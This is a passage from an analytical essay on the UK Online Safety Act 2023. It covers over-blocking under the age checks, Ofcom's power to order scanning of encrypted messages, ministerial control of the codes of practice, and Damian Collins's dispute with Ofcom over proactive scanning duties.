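Collins's position was only partly consistent. As chair and as minister he wanted criminal law to set the minimum standard, and he had long said that the phrase "legal but harmful" caused confusion. When the Labour MP Margaret Hodge asked him for minimum standards on such content, he reminded her that his committee had wanted duties based on defined areas of law. But his defence of Clause 13 would have worked almost as well for Clause 11, which also required companies to state a policy and apply it. His committee had advised ministers to delete Clause 11 because of how companies would probably respond to it, yet seven months later he asked MPs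 to judge a similar duty by what it strictly required. The amendments made Clause 13 better than Clause 11 but did not remove the incentive that had worried his committee.

Seven organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Article 19 and Index, wrote to the new Culture Secretary, Michelle Donelan, to oppose the adult duty, Computer Weekly reported. In late November 2022, about a month after Collins left office, Donelan announced that the government would drop it. The largest platforms would instead have to offer adults optional tools to filter what they saw. As the government was dropping the duty, Lesh's *The Online Harms Bill still threatens free speech and privacy* argued that it had never been the worst part of the Bill.

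### Age checks and lawful content since July 2025

Events gave Lesh some support, because the best-documented cases of platforms putting lawful content behind barriers came from the duties to protect children. Big Brother Watch had predicted this in 2021. Children can reach most large social networks, so a platform must either check ages or make the whole service suitable for a child. Collins's assurance about legal speech was never quite true of these duties, which require platforms to keep some lawful material away from under-18s. Adults can lose access too if a platform does not know their age.

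A week after those duties took effect, the BBC's verification team reported in *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* that X had restricted a video of a man searching the rubble in Gaza for his family's bodies, though it showed no bodies. X had also restricted footage of a drone exploding over Ukraine, in which nobody was hurt, and an image of Goya's painting *Saturn Devouring His Son*. A speech by the Conservative MP Katie Lam, which described the rape of a child by a grooming gang, was behind an age check on X but open to anyone on Parliament's website. Reddit required age checks for some groups about the two wars and about healthcare. Attenborough (2025) had already reported blocked protest footage for the Free Speech Union in *Protest footage blocked as online safety act comes into force*.

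These posts were still online, and adults who passed the age check could see them. That is a smaller loss than deletion, but it affects many people. By the platforms' own figures, up to 37 per cent of X's users and 59 per cent of Reddit's browse without logging in, and so without verifying their age.

It is less clear who was at fault. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video after the BBC asked about it, which suggests the law had not required the restriction. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told the BBC that companies might improve with practice, but some were possibly "over-blocking to undermine the Act". X's owner, Elon Musk, was campaigning against the law at the time. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed to cuts in moderation staff.

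Civil-society groups put at least part of the blame on the rules. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online*, a joint briefing for MPs in December 2025, traced the problem to the Act's fines, broad duties and vague definitions, and to Ofcom's codes. One of its examples is a restriction that comes from the rules themselves, so more careful moderation would not fix it. The rules class serious violence against imaginary creatures as harmful to children, including 17-year-olds, who can legally watch the same thing in a film with a 15 certificate.

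Lawful speech can also disappear when a whole site closes. UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act*, a petition that gathered just over 550,000 signatures, opened with the complaint that hobby forums, on subjects such as trains, football and hamsters, lacked the resources to comply. MPs debated it on 15 December 2025. The Labour MP Lewis Atkinson, who opened the debate, said that about 300 small forums had reportedly closed or moved to larger platforms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2025). The administrator of a Sunderland football forum told Atkinson that he had nearly shut it down. Atkinson had also heard that trolls could abuse the formal complaints system, a small-scale version of what Davis had feared.

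Another Labour MP, Anneliese Dodds, had looked into some of the reported closures. One site was a forum that encouraged suicide. Another, a community website, had closed one feature but was still running. The figure of 300 is therefore a poor measure of lawful speech lost, even if many of the forums were harmless.

The minister, Ian Murray, refused to repeal the Act, saying that it "does not limit freedom of speech. In fact, it protects it". He argued that adults could still look for legal content and that platforms had duties to protect expression. He also said that the statutory review would finish no earlier than 2029 (*Online Safety Act 2023: Repeal*). Julia Lopez, speaking for the Conservatives, had some sympathy with the petitioners but thought the Act was protecting children in many ways.

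Most critics asked for less than the petition's title suggested. The American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2025), joined Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch and Index in asking MPs for "sensible adjustments" in the December briefing. But EFF's own article about the briefing at first mentioned only repeal, and EFF added the word "reform" two days after the debate.

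### How common is over-removal?

The BBC's examples show that platforms restricted lawful news and political speech while citing the law, but the BBC could not say how many such posts there were. Its reporters concentrated on X and Reddit because those sites label what they restrict. Meta handles teenagers' accounts differently, which made its restrictions harder to find. The BBC also found that X was hiding a much larger amount of violent and pornographic material from users who had not verified their age, so the same system was doing at least part of what Parliament intended.

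Official statements and the Act's wording do not settle the matter either, because they do not show how often companies wrongly remove lawful speech. Ofcom has warned that it could fine firms for breaching their free-expression duties as well as for failing to protect children. The Act now requires firms to have "particular regard" to free expression, which is slightly stronger than the wording Young mocked.

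The European Union publishes better figures. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, told the Lords in August 2026 that platforms there had reversed 30 per cent, or about 50 million, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally over two years. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower. The total also includes decisions under the platforms' own rules, so it does not show how many mistakes a law caused.

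Irandoost and Parry want Ofcom to consider making the largest British services report how many complaints of each type they uphold and how long they take to handle them. In November 2026 Smith still listed "baked-in over-removal" among critics' complaints, while the Act's supporters complained that it had made little difference. Both could be right, since a poor filter can hide harmless posts and miss harmful ones. Complaint figures would help show where that is happening, but they would leave out people who never learn that a platform has hidden their posts. Finding those cases would require an independent reviewer to check a random sample of restricted posts and compare what British users can see with what the same platforms show elsewhere.

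## Does the law threaten encryption or give Ofcom too much power?

Many messaging services covered by the Online Safety Act, including WhatsApp and Signal, use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone holds the key to unscramble it. The company cannot read the messages it carries, so it cannot search them for illegal images.

A company that had to search encrypted messages could put software on each user's phone to check messages before the app encrypts them, a method engineers call client-side scanning. Or it could weaken the encryption, for instance by keeping its own key, which criminals and hostile states would then try to steal. Apple announced a client-side scanning system for child abuse images in 2021 but shelved it the next year after criticism, according to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child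 safety rules*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record.

### The power to order scanning

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited technology, meaning software that Ofcom or its appointee has certified as accurate enough. Orders about terrorism cover only public content. Orders about child sexual abuse cover content that people share "publicly or privately". Several things have to happen before Ofcom can make a company use a particular tool:

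1. The Secretary of State approves minimum standards of accuracy, after advice from Ofcom.
2. Ofcom or its appointee accredits the tool against those standards.
3. An expert whom Ofcom appoints reports on whether an order is justified and what it should require.
4. Ofcom warns the company and gives it time to respond.
5. Ofcom decides that the order is necessary and proportionate. It has to consider how common the illegal material is on the service, the effects on free expression, privacy and journalists' sources, and whether something less intrusive would work.

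The company can appeal, and an order lasts for up to three years. Ofcom can also order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology for detecting child abuse. For that kind of order, the Act drops the specific requirements to consider free expression, privacy, journalism and less intrusive methods. It is odd to leave privacy until later when it is the main objection to building the tool at all, though there is some logic to waiting, since nobody can measure the effects of a tool that does not exist yet.

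Big Brother Watch opposed the scanning of private messages as mass surveillance because the software would check everyone's messages, not only those of suspects. David Davis raised encryption in the Commons. In April 2023 the heads of seven messaging services, including WhatsApp and Signal, warned in an open letter that the Bill could force them to break end-to-end encryption. Signal said it would leave the UK rather than weaken its service.

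The Joint Committee had taken a more cautious position in 2021. It wanted companies to treat end-to-end encryption as a specific risk in their assessments and address it through the design of their services. It also asked the government to explain how an encrypted service should comply. These recommendations fitted Collins's general approach but did not solve the technical problem.

### Collins's answer on encryption

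Collins said in his Commons speech of 5 December 2022 that nobody was suggesting WhatsApp should be "de-encrypted" and that nothing in the Bill required encryption to end. He opposed any back door (a deliberate way around the encryption), even one meant only for the company or the police, because "other people tend to find their way in".

Collins wanted investigators to use metadata instead, meaning information about a message rather than its contents. He said Meta gathered a great deal of it from WhatsApp, including group names and the websites people visited before and after sending messages. If someone visited a site where serious crimes were taking place and then messaged another visitor to that site, he thought that should be grounds for an investigation, and that companies should hand over the relevant information without resisting.

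His description of the Bill was accurate only in the narrow sense that the Act's chapter on scanning orders never mentions encryption. Under section 125, a company ordered to use accredited technology must make whatever changes to its service "are necessary for the technology to be used effectively". On an encrypted service, that would mean scanning on the user's device or weakening the encryption. In September 2023 the minister Lord Parkinson assured peers that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible, but the chapter does not contain that condition.

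Collins's own warning about back doors also applies, at least partly, to client-side scanning. Scanning leaves the encryption intact, but anyone who gains control of the list of images the software looks for could make it look for something else.

Using metadata avoids that danger but still seriously intrudes on privacy. To find Collins's two users, someone would need records of which sites people visit and whom they message, and nearly all those people would be innocent. Even the two users might be innocent, such as journalists working on the same story. Metadata also doesn't show what a message contained, so the police can use it to help choose whom to investigate, but it can't be used to identify an image for removal.

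Parliament also treated metadata as sensitive. Schedule 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* forbids Ofcom to recommend, in its codes of practice, technology that analyses private messages or their metadata. Police can still seek such data under other laws, which was much of what Collins wanted, but Ofcom cannot include his alternative in the codes as a routine way of meeting the duty of care.

### Where the scanning power stands

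Ofcom published its guidance on scanning orders and its advice on accuracy in May 2026. It favoured accrediting tools through audits and rejected mandatory independent tests, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

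Ofcom cannot order a company to use a particular tool until one is accredited, and by mid-November it had not announced any accreditations. But the Act does not appear to make Ofcom wait before ordering a company to develop a tool. Ofcom could therefore issue development orders sooner, and these have weaker privacy safeguards.

Campaigners had wanted the new codes to include client-side scanning, but on 16 November Ofcom said that the Act gives it no power over people's devices. Martin notes that Ofcom left the question of scanning to section 121 and did not rule it out in future. A messaging app is part of a company's service even though it runs on the user's phone, so Ofcom's statement may not protect an encrypted app from an order.

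Ofcom's new detection measures apply only to content that users share publicly, and do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service. High costs or the need for a redesign are not enough to excuse a company. For encrypted chats, Ofcom's revised guidance lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms that a British police report supports. This is close to Collins's suggestion about group names, and Ofcom acknowledged that the guidance "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

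### Can ministers control the codes?

Critics also feared that the law would make Ofcom a super-regulator of speech and that ministers could steer it. Ofcom's codes are optional, but the Act treats a company that follows the relevant measures as having met its duty, which gives most companies a strong reason to follow them. Anyone with the power to change a code can therefore affect what people can say online.

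The 2021 draft bill would have let the Secretary of State direct Ofcom to alter a code of practice to reflect government policy. The Joint Committee wanted to remove that power, along with the minister's power to issue guidance to Ofcom. It accepted that ministers needed some say over national security and public safety in the codes on terrorism and child abuse, but wanted a new committee of both Houses to review how they used it.

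Ministers instead kept a power to direct changes "for reasons of public policy". In a briefing for peers, Carnegie UK (2023) called this a "significant interference" in Ofcom's independence. The trust also warned that if Ofcom had based a draft code on evidence, a minister who overruled it on policy grounds might struggle to show that the decision was rational, and a company could challenge the code in court. Ofcom had said that the power might weaken the regime.

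The government then dropped the public policy ground, as Carnegie UK's *Secretary of State powers in the Online Safety Bill* records. Carnegie UK still wanted to abolish the power, partly because a minister might use a direction to get around protections elsewhere in the Bill, such as those for encryption.

Section 44 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* partly prevents that. A minister can direct Ofcom to change a code to meet an international obligation or, for most codes, for "exceptional reasons" relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with another government. The test is looser for the codes on terrorism and child abuse, where reasons of national security or public safety need not be exceptional. No direction can require Ofcom to include a particular measure. The minister normally has to give reasons and publish the direction, but can withhold both if disclosure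 would harm national security, public safety or foreign relations. Parliament still learns that the direction exists and which kind of code it concerns.

This is a large improvement on the draft and achieves much of what the Joint Committee wanted. The foreign relations ground deserves the most attention. American politicians have accused Britain of imposing its online safety laws on foreign companies, so a minister might one day want to soften a code to settle a trade dispute, and could keep the details secret.

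Critics have a stronger argument in the order in which Ofcom has implemented the Act than in the label of super-regulator. The duties on illegal content came into force first, and Ofcom's rules to protect news, journalism and content of democratic importance on the largest platforms were still drafts in July 2026, according to *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. Users have some protection in the meantime. Irandoost and Parry point out that section 21 requires companies to hear complaints from users who think proactive technology has restricted their content in breach of the company's own terms. Proactive technology is software that looks for illegal or harmful content before anyone reports it.

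### Collins accuses Ofcom of doing too little

By 3 November 2026 Collins was worried that Ofcom was using too little of its power. He told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the central problem was how Ofcom interpreted section 10, which sets the duties on illegal content. By his account, Ofcom had told the committee in written evidence that platforms had no proactive obligation to scan for such content. He argued that the Act plainly contains a duty to prevent access to it. He and his colleagues had expected companies to look for illegal content, make it hard to find and remove it before anyone complained, though they had not expected perfection.

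He contrasted this with Canada's recent Safe Social Media Act, which he said expressly states that companies need not scan proactively. The comparison shows that the UK Parliament could have ruled out a duty to scan and did not, but it doesn't show that Parliament created one.

The wording of section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* supports part of his case. It requires companies to take proportionate measures to "prevent individuals from encountering priority illegal content", which a company can hardly do if it always waits for someone to see the content and report it. The section also contains a separate duty to take illegal content down swiftly once the company knows about it, so the duty to prevent must require something more.

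But section 10 does not explicitly require companies to scan. The measures it requires must be proportionate to the risk and to the company's size and capacity, and they can include redesigning a feature or blocking certain users. Companies must describe in their terms of service "any proactive technology used", which suggests that some will use none. Parliament would also have had little reason to create a separate power to order scanning for terrorism and child abuse, with a long list of safeguards in sections 121 to 124, if section 10 already required every service to scan.

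Ofcom acknowledges the duty to prevent people from encountering this content, and restates it almost word for word in a legal summary of May 2026. The two sides therefore disagree about what prevention requires in practice. Collins is right that a large platform that only responds to complaints is probably breaking the law. But he goes too far if he means the Act requires every platform to scan, because a small forum might meet the same duty by having a moderator read new posts.

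Jeremy Wright agreed with Collins that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Lorna Woods offered a less hostile explanation. She had assumed that Ofcom would go further without explicit instructions, but its codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. If she is right, Ofcom has responded cautiously to the flexibility that she and William Perrin valued in a general duty, by relying on the few detailed instructions it was given.

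### The new code on proactive technology

Thirteen days after Collins gave evidence, the government laid before Parliament a new code on proactive technology, along with changes to four existing codes. Ofcom had proposed the measures in June 2025, so they were not a response to him. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, lists what Ofcom now recommends for the services each measure covers:

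| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Hash matching | Software compares files with a database of known child abuse or terrorist material |
| Detection of new child abuse images | Software looks for images that no database contains yet |
| Bans | The service removes users who share or create child abuse content |
| Children's recommender feeds | The service keeps suspected illegal content out of the feed while it assesses it |
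| Protection from grooming | The service uses strong age checks to find the accounts that strangers should not be able to contact, unless it protects every account |

Either House can block the changes within 40 days. If neither does, they should take effect in February 2027.

The code brings Ofcom closer to Collins's reading of the Act, but only for some types of content. Martin reports that Ofcom dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on extending proactive technology to other harms.

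This caution is reasonable, and it reveals a problem with Collins's position. He had defended the duty of care as a way to regulate systems instead of posts. Scanning is a system, but it judges posts one at a time. That works fairly well for known child abuse images, which are illegal whoever shares them and whatever the caption says. Fraud, threats and stirring up hatred depend on context or intent, so software will make many more mistakes about them. If Ofcom adopted Collins's view of section 10 for every priority offence, it would greatly increase the risk of over-removal that his Joint Committee had tried to reduce.

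The measure on children's feeds is closer to his original idea. A service must still guess which posts may be illegal, but a post it wrongly suspects is only left out of children's recommendations while the service checks it.

### Can users predict what the rules will do?

Graham Smith's objection applies to both Collins's and Ofcom's readings of the Act. In November 2026 Smith argued that a law must let people predict, with reasonable certainty, what they have to do to comply. This is a basic principle of the rule of law and of the European Convention on Human Rights. Schedule 4 of the Act accordingly requires the measures in a code to be clear and detailed enough for companies to understand what they involve.

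Smith thinks users must be able to predict the effects too. When a platform removes a post to meet its duties under the Act, the law has affected the user's freedom of expression, even though Ofcom never contacted the user. Companies can learn rather little from a duty to "prevent" illegal content by "proportionate" means, and their users even less. Detailed codes help, which is a good argument for spelling out any duty to scan in a code instead of leaving companies to infer it from section 10.

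He also argues that politicians picture the wrong kind of company. The Act covers review sites, fundraising pages, online games and Wikipedia as well as large social networks. The government's impact assessment estimated that it would cover 25,000 British service providers, 80 per cent of them micro-businesses with fewer than ten employees. Many of these 20,000 or so micro-businesses probably have no recommender system of the kind Collins wanted to regulate.

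Proportionality is supposed to protect small providers, since section 10 takes account of a provider's size, but it also makes their duties less certain. A volunteer who runs a forum has to work out, usually without a lawyer, how much less than Facebook they can do and still comply. A law aimed only at large platforms with recommender systems would avoid much of this problem, but it would miss small sites devoted to serious crime.

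### Why has children's exposure not fallen?

The Lords committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, began the November hearing by noting that, nine months after the duties to protect children took effect, Ofcom had found no significant change in how much harmful material children were seeing. The witnesses and other observers have offered four kinds of explanation.

Collins and Wright blamed Ofcom's reluctance to use its powers, but Ofcom says some of those powers are too weak. In October 2026 Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek a court order against a site that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again. He also wanted a lower threshold for urgent orders, and orders that would automatically cover copies of a blocked site. These changes would help most against small foreign sites, and less against a large platform that complies with a code whose requirements are too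 lax.

Woods thought it was too early to judge, because the codes had taken so long to arrive and enforcement was only beginning. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, had told MPs much the same two weeks before, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said Ofcom was about to enter a phase of "achieving impact and compliance", and gave X as an early example of a company that had changed. Ofcom has blamed the slow pace partly on its legal duties to consult, gather evidence and respect human rights, which are safeguards that critics of a powerful regulator would want it to keep.

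Wright suggested that harms were multiplying, so a lack of improvement might mean the Act was preventing things from getting worse. That is possible, but people could use the same argument to excuse almost any result unless someone can show which harms have grown and which have shrunk. Smith doubts that amendments can fix a law he considers badly designed from the start. He expects governments to keep alternating between flexible duties and detailed rules.

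Nine months of results are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but later data could be. If enforcement is the problem, children's exposure to harmful material should drop on the services Ofcom acts against and stay level elsewhere. If the Act only needs time, exposure should drop across most large platforms as they adopt the codes. If platforms follow the codes fully and children still see as much harmful material, the problem is the codes or the Act itself.

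The government plans to ban under-16s from social media, which would restrict access to platforms instead of making their design safer. Ofcom has already postponed limits on how other users can interact with children's livestreams because the ban would make those limits unnecessary.
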